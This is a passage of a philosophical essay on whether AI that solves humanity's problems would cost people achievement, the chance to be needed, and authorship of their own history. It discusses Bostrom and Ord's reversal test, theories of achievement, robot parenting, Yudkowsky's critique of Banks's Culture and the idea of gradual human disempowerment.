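All these theories ultimately rest on people's judgements about particular cases, and those judgements may favour whatever people are used to. Bostrom and a fellow philosopher, Toby Ord, devised a check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). The paper cites a study of California electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of each group preferred the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% preferred the one the other group had.

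Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies when someone thinks that increasing a quantity would make things worse overall. The test is to ask whether decreasing it would make things better. A person who answers no is claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few levels can be best in this way, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were, and the person should explain why it is. Someone who can't may simply be attached to how things are. Bostrom and Ord's main example was intelligence, which some people don't want raised but hardly anyone wants lowered.

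Here the quantity is the share of useful problems that machines solve, and lowering it would mean giving work back to people. In 1873 the British mathematician William Shanks published pi to 707 decimal places, calculated by hand, but a mistake made almost 200 of them wrong. He then spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers, which a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. Lederman feels sad about Shanks but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand, and almost nobody would abolish computers to make people like Shanks necessary again.

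The test is hardest to dismiss when it concerns a whole field. Suppose AI had solved every problem in your field for as long as anyone could remember. Would you ask for a ban on it so that people would need you instead? They would have to pay more and wait longer for answers, and some problems would never be solved. Such a ban would be hard to defend in public, yet keeping AI out of a field today would have the same result.

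But someone who refuses the ban can still think that something is lost. The reversal test is about whether a change is good or bad overall. A person who would never bring back smallpox to give doctors more to do values health more than doctors' usefulness, but may still value that usefulness.

One reply to the test is that people have built their lives on present arrangements. A mathematician may have given thirty years to a problem in the reasonable belief that the world needed someone to solve it. In the reversed case, where AI has always done the work, nobody has made that commitment. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of explanation, and compare it with the reluctance of the United States to adopt the metric system, which may be better but would be disruptive to switch to. They also point out that the disruption happens once, while the benefits of a change can be permanent. The reply therefore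 supports bringing AI into a field gradually, or helping those who lose by it, but it doesn't show that people born later would lack anything.

To deal with switching costs, Bostrom and Ord also designed a double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water lowers everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy restores it. Years later the poison clears, so intelligence is about to rise above its old level. Hardly anyone would put the poison back to prevent that, which suggests that raising intelligence would have been good in the first place. The test is less useful for work that people are needed to do. Suppose a crop disease gives agronomists far more to do, AI takes over the extra work, and then the disease dies out, leaving them with less to do than at the start. Nobody would bring the disease back, mainly because it would destroy food. Switching off the AI would restore the agronomists'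 old role without destroying food, but whether to do that is the question already in dispute.

A stronger reply is that losing one field is different from losing all of them. If AI takes over eel biology, the biologist can study something else or become a nurse, but if it takes over everything, she has no other work to move to. Similarly, losing one of forty friends may do little harm, but losing all forty could do more than forty times as much. Bostrom and Ord say that their reversal test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to include a best point. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

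Someone who gives this reply can also answer the reversed question by saying that, if they had been born into a world where a machine had already answered everything, they might want some of the problems back. That answer would pass the test because it shows no special attachment to the present. Bostrom and Ord say the same may be true of the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. But anyone who wanted problems back would have to say which ones. Few people would choose cancer, and if only harmless problems came back, it isn't clear that anyone would need them solved.

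## The view that achievement and being needed are good in themselves

Some philosophers think achievement is good in itself, whatever it produces. Others think the same of meeting people's needs. If AI solved every serious problem and left people only harmless ones, solving those could still be an achievement, even if nobody needed the answers. An AI that can do everything threatens the good of meeting needs more directly, because people can't meet a need that a machine has already met, but they can still do hard things that a machine can also do.

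### What makes something an achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives the most influential theory of achievement in her book *Achievement* (2015). She divides an achievement into a process and a product. When someone climbs a mountain, the process is the climb and the product is reaching the top. The process must be difficult, and it must competently cause the product. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) stresses that the product doesn't have to be valuable on this theory.

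Bradford calls a process difficult when it takes a lot of intense effort. Competent causation requires people to understand well enough how their actions bring the result about, which rules out flukes. Someone who typed random symbols for a year and happened to produce a proof would have worked hard and caused the proof, but not competently.

Bradford uses perfectionism to explain why effort can be valuable even when its product is not. Perfectionism is the view that it is good for people to exercise the capacities most characteristic of human beings, and she counts the will and reason among them. Difficult tasks exercise the will, and bringing something about competently exercises reason. A climber who reaches a summit in thick fog, with no view and nobody to impress, has therefore still done something good. A valuable product makes an achievement better, so curing a disease is a better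 achievement than climbing in fog.

If Bradford is right, AI does much less damage than mathematicians fear. When ChatGPT proved the PhD student's lemma, it didn't make the lemma any easier to prove by hand.

The theory also counts some unlikely things as achievements. Scripter applies it to Amazon warehouse workers, who collect goods by following directions on a handheld scanner. The work is exhausting, and some warehouses hold "power hour" speed contests. On Bradford's account, a worker who keeps up the pace for a whole shift may well have achieved something. Scripter mentions a reply by the philosopher Sukaina Hirji, who thinks achievement should involve capacities such as creativity as well as persistence. Bradford's theory may also have to count Rawls's mathematician as achieving something when he finishes counting the blades of grass on a large enough lawn.

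Tasioulas (2024) avoids that result by describing achievement as the exercise of human powers in meeting difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. He considers achievement arguably the core intrinsic value of work. Requiring a worthwhile end makes achievement more vulnerable to AI. If a machine has already reached every such end, people can still do difficult things, but on his account those things would not count as achievements.

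### The achievement gap

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue in "Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap" (2021) that workers can lose the chance to achieve things even if they keep their jobs. As Scripter explains, they judge an achievement by the value of what it produces, the nature of the person's causal contribution, how much the person's commitment required of them, and how voluntary it was. They weigh these together, so something weak on one measure can still be an achievement. They think automation tends to weaken people's achievements on the first three.

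Suppose a mathematician thinks of a good question about prime numbers and gives it to an AI system, which returns a proof the next morning. She spends two months checking the proof and writing an explanation that her colleagues can follow.

The theorem is as valuable as if she had proved it herself, but Danaher and Nyholm look at the value of what a person's own tasks produce. They compare workers who maintain machines to a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform it. The mathematician does better than the road crew because her own tasks produced a question and an explanation. A good question can be worth a great deal, and Bernhard Riemann is famous partly for posing one he couldn't answer.

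Her causal contribution is weaker. Nobody would have proved the theorem that week if she hadn't asked, but buying a ticket also helps to cause a lottery win, and Danaher and Nyholm don't call that an achievement. Unlike the lottery winner, she had good reason to expect success. She is more like a patron who chooses a good architect for a cathedral and is as surprised by the design as everyone else. Big Think reports Nyholm's later suggestion that more and more people may end up like the Google DeepMind employee who placed the stones for the company's Go program, carrying out tasks "whose intelligence lies elsewhere". That description would fit her if she had only typed in someone else's question.

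Proving the theorem by hand might have taken her three years and caused her much despair, but she has spent only two months on it. She could make the work harder by rechecking every line, but Danaher and Nyholm say that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. If a computer has already checked the proof in Lean, she adds little by looking for errors by hand. She would still gain something by reading the proof to understand it, because the computer's check can't give her that understanding.

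She also seems to have chosen freely to use AI. Danaher and Nyholm doubt that automation makes work much less voluntary, but mathematics in 2026 gives some reason to disagree. Some of the early-career mathematicians in the MIT students' survey seem to use AI, despite disliking it, because they fear falling behind. If the mathematician would have preferred the three years of struggle but publishing so slowly would have hurt her career, her choice was less free than it looks.

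The mathematician has achieved something, though less than if she had found the proof herself. Bradford's theory gives a similar result, since the mathematician competently caused the explanation but not the proof. Her achievement would be smaller if the AI could also write a better explanation, and smaller still if it asked better questions.

One way to restore the missing achievement is to credit it to a larger group. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that workers might see themselves as members of a team, as most people behind great achievements have been. The Riemann proof could then belong to Alpöge, the engineers who built Claude, and the thousands of mathematicians whose papers it learned from. This idea has some merit, but it offers little comfort to any one of them, because each person's share is tiny and the main ideas in the proof may not have come from any of them.

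### Whether there is a gap at all

Danaher and Nyholm took the word "gap" from discussions of responsibility. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the owner, the programmers and the company may all have behaved reasonably. There is then a responsibility gap, because nobody is to blame even though someone seems to owe the family an answer. An achievement gap is meant to be the opposite case, in which something good happens and nobody deserves the praise.

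Tigard (2021), in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, accepts that automation threatens achievement and that the threat calls for a policy response. But he argues that the idea of a gap rests on several ambiguities, and that there are no achievement gaps if the question is one of responsibility. The pedestrian's family has a complaint if nobody answers for the death, but nobody has a complaint if an AI proves a theorem and there is no one to congratulate. The only person who might have lost something is the one who would have proved it herself. This makes the word "gap" misleading, but it doesn't show that she lost nothing.

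Scripter finds a different ambiguity in Danaher and Nyholm's claim, which matters more for how large the loss is. They could mean only that automation will remove some chances for achievement at work, which Scripter accepts. Or they could mean that it will leave fewer chances overall, which he thinks they haven't shown, because automation can also create chances.

It can do so through what he calls achievement spread, where a machine takes over a subordinate task, which lets more people, including less skilled ones, achieve the main aim. His example is medical diagnosis. The investor Kai-Fu Lee describes a Chinese app that draws on more than 400 million publications to advise doctors. With a tool like this, specialists in Boston may lose their advantage in spotting cancer, but a doctor in rural West Virginia can save patients who would otherwise have died. Since medicine aims to heal people,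 Scripter counts this as a gain in achievement.

Scripter raises an objection to his own example. A miracle healer who could cure any illness by touch would do a lot of good, but her cures would be too easy to be achievements. If a company sold this power to everyone, doctors' cures would be too easy as well. He replies that real doctors would still have plenty of difficult work, such as surgery and choosing treatments, even if AI made the diagnosis.

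Automation can also lead to an achievement swap, freeing people to attempt something else worth achieving. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had taken over difficult, tedious calculations, so economists now spend their time on modelling, which is also difficult but more enjoyable. Bank tellers made a more modest swap when cash machines arrived, moving from counting out notes to advising customers.

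Scripter is right that we can infer little about a whole job from a loss in one task. But spread and swaps both depend on there being hard tasks that people still have reason to do, and he limits his reply about doctors to the near and middle term. In Bostrom's post-instrumental condition, AI would do the surgery and the modelling too. Swaps can also be short-lived. AI gave a mathematician something new to achieve in May 2026, when Will Sawin improved the AI's construction for Erdős's problem. Whether a person makes the next such improvement depends on whether anyone asks the AI first.

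Scripter also expects achievement to spread mainly where people aren't competing. The doctor in West Virginia loses nothing when a doctor in Boston also saves a life, but only one person or machine can be the first to prove a theorem. So his argument is more reassuring about medicine than about research.

Scripter thinks Danaher and Nyholm have misdescribed their own warehouse example. Choosing a route between the shelves was never much of an achievement. The scanner takes away workers' control by telling them where to go and letting managers track their output in real time. One worker said, "Eight hours can last 24 h because you are in a limbo." Scripter calls this an autonomy gap, and warns that managers who mistake it for an achievement gap may hand out prizes and leave the surveillance in place. A successful transition would presumably get rid of such jobs, or at least the need to take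 them. The mathematician's loss would remain, because she already had control over her work.

### Trying, and other kinds of meaning

Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther argue that automation also creates "striving gaps", because it removes the point of trying as well as the chance of success. So even if trying is what matters, they deny that people can go on doing it however good the machines are. They reason that a person can rationally intend to do something only if there is a realistic chance of doing it. Once Sisyphus has seen his boulder roll back down often enough, he can still push it, but he can't sensibly intend to leave it at the top. Similarly, nobody could sensibly set out to be the first to cure a disease if they knew that AI would cure it before they could.

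This seems right about aims that AI will reach first. The Italian mathematician who spent years on the Riemann hypothesis had a small but real chance of proving it for most of that time, and the machine's proof doesn't make those years irrational. But a student who begins now can't have the same aim. The student can still try to understand the proof or to find a different one without help. A striving gap therefore limits what people can hope to add to the world, but they can still strive for something of their own.

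Rüther went on to generalise the idea. He thinks that automating a task can remove other kinds of meaning besides achievement, and calls these losses meaningfulness gaps (Scripter 2026, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*). For example, if a daughter has AI write the eulogy for her father's funeral, she misses the chance to work out what she wanted to say about him, and that loss has little to do with how difficult the eulogy is to write.

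In his summary of *The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics*, Rüther (2025) proposes asking how far a gap extends before deciding how serious it is. The questions include whether AI replaces all of a task, whether people keep some control, how many people are affected and whether the change is permanent. The mathematician has given up only part of her task and kept control of it, but she has permanently lost the chance to prove that theorem first. These questions help describe a loss, but judging how bad it is also requires a view of why the lost thing was valuable, and Bradford and Tasioulas disagree about that.

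### Service to others

Lederman considers the loss of service more important. He defines service as work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, including the work of bankers and lawyers as well as nurses. He says that this work makes the lives of those who do it go well, and he spends little time arguing that it is good in itself because he thinks this is clear.

A thought experiment can test the claim by holding everything else fixed. In one case, an engineer lays a pipe that brings a village its first clean water. In another, a landslide diverts a spring towards the village, and the engineer lays an identical pipe in the next valley, where, unknown to her, nobody lives any more. The villagers are equally healthy in both cases, and the engineer works just as hard, with the same skill, and goes home equally pleased. Most people would probably still say that her life went better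 when the village needed her pipe. A hedonist would disagree, but anyone who shares the judgement has to explain it by something other than the villagers' health or the engineer's effort.

But the example doesn't show that people lose anything when there are no needs left to meet. Forgiveness is good, yet a world where nobody did wrong would be no worse for having nothing to forgive. Friendship is different, because a life without it lacks something even if all else goes well. If service is like forgiveness, the end of need removes the reason for it without any loss. Lederman must think service is more like friendship, since he holds that everyone should see the end of needed work as some loss.

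Lederman criticises Marx's notes of 1844, but they offer a reason to agree with him here. In comments on a book by the economist James Mill, Marx imagined people producing things as human beings rather than as traders. In that case, I would put something of my own character into what I made for you. When you used it, I would know that my work had met a human need, and you would recognise me as someone who had helped to complete your life. If Marx is right, people have a lasting need to be useful to one another, and AI could leave that need unmet even if it met all their others.

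That is a large conclusion to draw from a theory of human nature, and something can be distinctively human without being good, as fraud is. It is easier to believe the more modest claim that people come to know and value one another partly through what they do for each other.

Even Marx's account doesn't clearly require the maker to be the only one who could have met the need, or the best at meeting it. A boy may love the jumper his grandmother knitted even though a factory would have made a warmer one, and both of them know that she made it. Marx also complained that people who produce for exchange make things for others only to get something back. He wasn't defending paid jobs, and the end of wages might remove an obstacle to the kind of production he wanted.

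### Whether capable AI spoils the work people go on doing

The grandmother can knit because nobody minds a slightly colder jumper. It is harder to say what happens to serious work when a machine could do it better. O'Brien (2025), in *All Play and No Work?*, is concerned with work that people find valuable in itself, such as science, philosophy and art. He argues that AI could reduce the incentive to do it and so lead to "a great deskilling of humanity". He also makes a bolder claim, that even if people carry on with this work, the mere existence of AI systems that can do it would undermine its meaning and value. (He concludes that there is some reason to slow AI down, and he rejects games as a substitute.)

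The bolder claim can be reconstructed as an argument with three premises:

1. Research and art are valuable partly because a person's effort adds something to the world.
2. Once AI can do the same work more efficiently, the world no longer depends on that person's effort for the result.
3. If the world doesn't depend on the effort, the effort loses that part of its value, even if the person never uses AI.

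The premise that effort matters for what it adds fits science well, but it fits art less well if a work's value depends on who made it. Bertram (2026), in *A note on the threat to art from AI*, was at first comforted by this thought. When he looks at Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, he sees more than a pretty object that an AI might have produced, because the painting came out of a particular person's life and struggles. No machine could add that painting to the world, however well it painted. But an audience that cared only about the image might not mind if a machine had made it, and a proof reflects its author much less than a painting does.

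The premise about dependence is true only if someone will use the AI. Suppose a system that could solve the eel problem sits idle because nobody thinks to ask it. If the biologist then finds the answer, she has added something, since otherwise nobody would have known it. But she can't claim that her thirty years of work were necessary. She is like a villager who digs a well by hand beside an idle mechanical digger. Her neighbours need the water and get it from her, but they didn't need her to dig for it, because the machine could have done it. In practice, this distinction may not protect many people, because somebody will usually ask the AI if an answer costs as little as OpenAI paid for its August results.

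The remaining premise is too strong as it stands. Charles Darwin hurried to publish his theory of natural selection because Alfred Russel Wallace had arrived at the same idea. The world would have had the theory at about the same time without Darwin, and few people think this makes his work less valuable. Researchers have always had capable rivals, so their work can't become less valuable just because someone else could do it.

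Unlike an AI system, Wallace could work on only one question at a time, which left plenty for everyone else. A hospital likewise needs a nurse whom many others could replace, because those others are busy with their own patients. But many copies of an AI system can work at once, as OpenAI's did on the Navier–Stokes problem. If computing becomes cheap enough, AI systems may never be so busy that they leave a patient or problem for people.

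O'Brien's conclusion is therefore most convincing about being needed, and only once capable AI is cheap and people are willing to use it. It is less convincing about achievement. On Bradford's theory, a theorem that Peter Scholze proves without AI is as great an achievement as it would have been in 2020, since it is just as difficult and he causes it just as competently. Danaher and Nyholm might give less credit to someone who avoided AI only to keep the work hard, because they don't count arbitrary difficulty. A mathematician who avoids AI to understand the subject better could reasonably reply that the difficulty isn't arbitrary.

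*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) gives the example of a wealthy family that prefers to cook its own meal, although it could have a professional chef do it. The existence of chefs doesn't make the family's dinner pointless, but the family is cooking for itself. If it ran a soup kitchen, its enjoyment of cooking would be a poor excuse for insisting on serving bad soup to 200 hungry people when a chef was available.

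Knowing what AI can do may be a separate source of harm. In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, Cordasco and Véliz (2025) argue that halting only the technology that would replace workers would fail to preserve their self-esteem, because they would know that a policy was artificially keeping them useful. This argument concerns how workers would see themselves, which could differ from whether anyone needs them, since a worker who had never heard of the policy might feel fine.

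### The robot parent

Bostrom's example of a robot parent is the hardest test for the view that being needed is good in itself, because few people want to give up parenting and the child's interests are also at stake. As Lederman puts the case, if you would snap at your child and the robot wouldn't, it would be selfish of you to get in its way.

Lederman's reply about small needs is plausible for making breakfast or reading a bedtime story, where a child loses very little if a parent does it worse than a robot would. It isn't plausible when the child has a fever that might be meningitis, because a parent who sent the robot away in order to feel useful would be risking the child's life.

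The size of a need matters, but so does whether a particular person has to meet it. When a child with meningitis needs antibiotics, it doesn't matter who notices the symptoms. But if a girl wants her father to watch her in the school play, a robot can't take his place, even if it would pay closer attention. If he has shouted at her and she needs an apology, it has to come from him, although a robot that never shouted would have spared her the need for one.

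Many acts of care involve both kinds of need at once. When a mother sits up with her feverish child, someone has to watch the child's temperature, and the child also wants her mother there. A robot could do the watching while the mother held her hand. Bostrom's argument applies strongly to the watching, and parents who take pride in doing that themselves should probably give it up. His argument is much weaker for the hand-holding, because a robot that held the child's hand would be doing something different from what her mother does, rather than doing it better.

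This way of being needed is secure only as long as people go on wanting each other. Greenberg's friend no longer preferred every one of her friends to an AI. A child raised mostly by a patient robot might come to want the robot, rather than her father, at the school play. He would then have lost his place because her wants had changed, even though all her needs were still met. Parents who keep reading the bedtime stories themselves, even badly, may be protecting their children's desire for their company as well as their own enjoyment.

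People can be needed in this way by only a few others. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* looks for a precedent in 18th-century aristocrats, who did not see work as a source of meaning and whose life at court it describes as close to "a purely relational world". But most workers today are useful mainly to people they will never know. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *Work, Play, Reality* stresses general recognition of how different kinds of work, "whether of hand, brain, or heart", help sustain the common good. Families and friends can't easily replace that, and not everyone has them. A widowed bus driver without children may be useful to 400 passengers a day but have nobody at home who needs them. Self-driving buses would still get the passengers to work, but the driver would no longer be useful to them.

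## The view that humanity loses its place as author of its own history

A generous society might help a bus driver displaced by AI find a choir, new friends and plenty to do. Some people think that even if it did the same for everyone displaced, and they all ended up as satisfied as before, humanity as a whole would still have lost something, because it would no longer be making its own history. That loss could matter even to someone who never solved a famous problem or wanted to.

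### The lion in Narnia

The best-known argument for this view concerns the Culture, a society in the science-fiction novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks describes a population of thirty trillion, free from hunger, want and disease. They live for about four centuries, most can release drugs into their own blood at will, and any work they do is more like a hobby. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the starships and often the artificial worlds where most people live. The ships need no human crew, so the people aboard have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

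Even people in the Culture want to be useful. Its small branch called Contact deals with other civilisations and helps the less fortunate ones, which lets everyone else feel useful vicariously.

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, argues that the Culture's main problem is the Minds, because they have taken over from people as the main characters of its history. He compares them with Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children supposedly help Aslan to free Narnia from the White Witch, but he musters the army before they arrive and defeats her himself. The children are "just along for the ride". Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without Aslan, because the children could then lead the armies themselves.

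Yudkowsky's complaint applies even to perfectly behaved Minds. It would therefore remain if better laws stopped the Minds from manipulating people, which admirers of the novels might see as the real problem. He asks readers whether, with the same technology, health, wealth and freedom either way, they would want new superintelligences "on your same playing field" or would rather people remained the main characters, with no higher beings above them. He thinks people alive today might well prefer to remain the main characters.

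He imagines an opponent objecting that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the wealth. He fairly replies that this makes the Minds a downside people must accept to have the wealth. Likewise, a patient who would rather get well without surgery isn't against surgery, but still sees it as a downside.

It is less clear how much the preference proves. One reader of the essay replied that they would definitely want the superintelligences, if only for the diversity. Another complained that Yudkowsky was simply stating his intuitions. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know what an argument about ultimate values could consist of, beyond sharing the mental images behind one's preferences.

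The preference could also be plain envy. Yudkowsky has some defence against that charge, since he believes the universe is big enough to contain vast numbers of minds far greater than his, and says this doesn't trouble him. But he objects to having them here, doing the things that people would otherwise have done.

Yudkowsky also does not oppose people growing into greater minds. He thinks the Culture's humans should obviously become Minds themselves, at a pace that is good for them, and he counts it as a fault that they seem no smarter after four hundred years. A reader pointed out that whoever grew fastest would become the main character. Yudkowsky suggested that society could slow such people down or separate them from others, so that nobody had to race. A neighbour who had grown into a Mind would at least have started out human, though that might not comfort someone whose work she had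 made unnecessary.

### Roles that someone hands out

Yudkowsky thinks the Culture's good works don't solve the problem. If people's lives are worth living only because they help others, they lose their reason to live once no one needs help. Even before then, the Minds could help better and faster than people can. He thinks "cute little roles" that any Mind could perform almost instantly won't give people's lives meaning.

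Banks is more hopeful. He says people hate to feel useless, and that one of the most important tasks in running a contented society is to let them feel they still contribute. For example, a factory in the Culture may need some intelligent supervision, and society can adjust the amount to match how much supervising people want to do.

Suppose a volunteer folds towels at a hospital every afternoon, and a machine refolds them every night. If she found out, she would probably feel foolish. If patients used the towels as she had folded them, she would have done something for them, even though the hospital could have managed without her. Banks's factory supervisors may be like the volunteer whose towels are used. But neither they nor the volunteer has much say in what happens next, so such roles could at best replace some of the usefulness people had lost, but not their part in making history.

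People might be happy despite this loss. *Varieties of Doom*, a 2025 essay, describes a novella in which a superintelligence creates a custom set of friends for each person, so that nobody has to spend all day watching her be better at everything. She expects people to forget their real position relative to her, and the essay guesses that she is right. That is plausible, but people who forgot the loss would still not have regained what they lost.

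### Archimedes' letter

Some mathematicians already describe a collective loss of this kind. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) asked Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, why he had cried over what AI was doing to the field. Strogatz answered with a story about Archimedes, who wrote to a fellow mathematician, Eratosthenes, more than two thousand years ago about his work on curved shapes. Archimedes predicted that "there will be no lack of discoverers" to add to the theorems they had found. Strogatz's voice broke as he told the story. He feels that Archimedes was writing to people like him, and leaving them the problems he couldn't solve.

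Thompson distinguishes science as a craft from science as a conversation. West African chimpanzees open nuts with stones just as their ancestors did 4,000 years ago, whereas people copy one another and then improve on what they copied. Scientists are dealing with other people when they build on a predecessor's work or try to prove an expert wrong. Thompson thinks that OpenAI's hundreds of proofs succeed brilliantly as craft but interrupt a conversation among people that has lasted many centuries.

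The complaint that humanity is no longer the author of its own history is different from a complaint about losing priority. If a rival in Kyoto had proved a theorem before Strogatz, Strogatz would have lost the chance to be first, but people would still have been continuing the work of Archimedes. When an AI system proves the theorem, the rival loses the chance to be first too.

The conversation may not have stopped, though. AI systems learned their mathematics from people's papers, and Roman Sauer found his own favourite trick in two of OpenAI's solutions. AI also lets new people take part. Thompson mentions Shanmu Jin, a Chinese medical resident who used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture after professional mathematicians had failed for decades.

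The conversation is also partly imaginary. In The Believer's *An Interview with Steven Strogatz*, Strogatz said he felt he knew what Archimedes was like, but added, "I'm sure I'm kidding myself." The letter to Eratosthenes, now known as *The Method*, disappeared for centuries. A Danish scholar identified it in 1906 beneath the text of a medieval prayer book, so Newton and Leibniz had developed calculus without reading it. Even so, they were the sort of discoverers Archimedes had predicted. A mathematician writing today to the people of the year 4000 could tell them everything we know, but couldn't honestly promise that they would be the ones to add to it.

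### Projects too strange to join

Strogatz also fears that the days when we understand mathematics "may be numbered", as he said in a clip that Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete* replayed.

Lederman and Hofstadter, who compare humans to cockroaches, have the same fear about everything superior minds might do. Lederman expects to lose the rough understanding that lets him feel part of humanity's projects, including art and efforts to improve the world as well as research.

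People may not need to know how a project works to feel part of it, as long as they understand what it is for. Some 600 million people watched the first Moon landing in 1969. Hardly any of them could have calculated the spacecraft's course, but they knew what the Moon was and could see why someone might want to walk on it.

By that standard, AI's mathematics in 2026 isn't alien yet, because people posed the problems that OpenAI's model solved in October. Aaronson expects the results to prove useful once people understand them. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but points out that people could also leave the understanding to AI.

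The more immediate worry is that results will arrive faster than people can absorb them. Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher in India, raises it in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026). Sadhukhan enjoys finding an idea even if someone else found it first, but feels an additional happiness at the thought of having added, however modestly, "to what we know". It is doubtful whether results that nobody has time to read are part of what "we" know.

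Time and good teachers could help with that. They would help less if AI systems also chose the questions and no person could see the point of them.

### Losing influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how something like this could happen without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work and so can't neglect people too badly. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on their labour. Competition would push firms and governments to keep replacing people, who could end up with no influence and perhaps without the means to survive.

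Most of this is a warning about dangers that a successful transition would avoid. But Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder case, in which people stay at least as well off as they are now while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. They still call this "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals it chooses.

It is hard to tell from this whether they value choosing for its own sake. The economy they picture ends up devoted to huge calculations that serve no human purpose, and people could object to that waste without caring who made the decisions. If AI systems were certain to do whatever people would have chosen after long and careful thought, the danger would be gone, but Yudkowsky's complaint would remain, because he objects to Minds that already look after people well.

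### Being governed well

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill asked whether people lose anything by leaving decisions to a wiser ruler who would make better ones. He imagined a good despot with superhuman mental powers who manages all of a nation's affairs. Mill objected that the people would become passive, because they would have no reason to think about anything beyond their private lives. This would seriously harm their characters, but they might avoid that harm by staying active in other ways.

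Imagine two towns, each on a river that floods. In the first, the residents argue for six years, reject one plan, raise the money for another and build a wall. In the second, an AI governor that everyone trusts builds an identical wall in the same six years, while the residents spend their evenings on other things that keep their minds just as active. Both walls hold. I suspect many people would still say the first town has something to be proud of that the second lacks.

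That pride is hard to explain. In the first town each resident had one vote in 9,000, and a woman who voted against the wall got it anyway. She had no more control over the outcome than she would have had in the second town. If she has something that the people of the second town lack, it may be equal standing. Her neighbours outvoted her, but each of their votes counted the same as hers, and she might be on the winning side next time. In the second town, someone always knows better than she does. This is close to Yudkowsky's wish that people should have no higher beings above them.

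People do seem to care about their nation governing itself. In 1905 Norwegians voted by 368,208 to 184 to end their union with Sweden, though Sweden had hardly oppressed them. But they also expected to look after Norway's interests better than Sweden had, so the vote doesn't show whether they would still have wanted independence if Sweden had been certain to do it better.

The value also seems to have limits. The AI governor might have been able to finish the wall in one year, while the town was still arguing in the third year when a flood killed 40 people. In that case, few survivors would say the debate had been worth it. They might still want to make the next decision themselves if less depended on it.

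People might go on voting. In Banks's Culture, anyone can propose a referendum on anything, and every citizen, human or machine, has a vote. Ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight a great war, and the minority broke away and declared itself neutral. Yudkowsky's essay leaves out these votes, which make the Culture's people look less like Lewis's children. But Banks says that the levers of power are very widely distributed "and very short", and machines usually carry out what the voters decide, while people take turns as liaison officers.

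Voters can also keep their power but stop using their judgement. Suppose a town council has an AI adviser that has been right 199 times out of 200. Overruling it would usually be reckless, so the councillors learn to approve whatever it recommends. SciLogs' *The Mathematician's Essay* quotes Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, who warns that if we leave AI to draw its own conclusions, we will be "relinquishing agency over our practical decisions".

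Taking expert help need not go that far. One of Yudkowsky's readers remarked that when the tap breaks, people call a plumber instead of contemplating their self-reliance. The household remains just as independent, because the plumber only mends the tap, and the family still makes decisions such as whether to have another child. On this view, a town could let AI design its flood wall and still be the author of its own history, provided the residents decided what kind of town they wanted.

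### Who counts as "we"

Another of Yudkowsky's readers never expected to be the main character anyway, and asked, "so why should I care?" History gives this reply a good deal of support, because even if humanity has been the author of its history, most people have had very little influence over it. A serf in 1400 had almost no say in anything outside the village, and would have taken little comfort in knowing that the lord who made the decisions was also human.

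Many people who watched the Moon landing were proud of it, though they had taken no part in it, and the descendants of serfs eventually won the vote. While humans are in charge, other humans can hope to join them. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, nobody can hope to join the Minds, the AIs that run society, without becoming one. Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore has a good reason to care about people being able to grow.

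The pride people took in the Moon landing also raises a problem for him. If someone can be proud of astronauts they never met, it isn't obvious why a citizen of the Culture can't be proud of the Minds. The answer depends on whether the Minds are part of "we". In the novels they are fellow citizens, and people make friends with them.

One of Yudkowsky's readers objected to the comparison with Narnia because people created the Minds, whereas nobody in Narnia created Aslan. Yue Tu, commenting on Lederman's essay, calls AI "humanity's offspring" and expects that people will one day be to AI what monkeys are to us. *Varieties of Doom* considers a machine species that learned from human culture and resembled us in temperament. It estimates that a future with that species would be 70% as valuable as one with us, even if the machines had killed us all. The figure is a guess, and a successful transition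 would not involve a massacre. But anyone who accepts the figure should think that such machines could make a history worth having while people were alive to enjoy it.

Even if we think of AIs as humanity's children, the history they make might not be ours. A mother can be proud of her daughter's work as a surgeon, but she didn't do the operations herself. Parents also expect their children to take over as they grow old, whereas AI could take over from healthy 25-year-olds. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, AIs have designed new AIs for nearly all of the Culture's history, so the Minds, its most advanced AIs, are very distant descendants of the people who built the first ones. Today's systems are closer to us because they learned from what people wrote and still work largely on problems that people give them. But most people had no part in building them and may not feel like their parents.

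A different reply is that people need protection from one another. In the Culture, a machine follows each murderer around for life to prevent another murder. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that people who sought glory in war have destroyed many societies, and that humanity needs something like the Minds to stop them. This may be an excellent reason to have Minds, but it doesn't show that people would give up nothing in exchange. Minds also wouldn't need to make all of a society's scientific discoveries in order to protect people.

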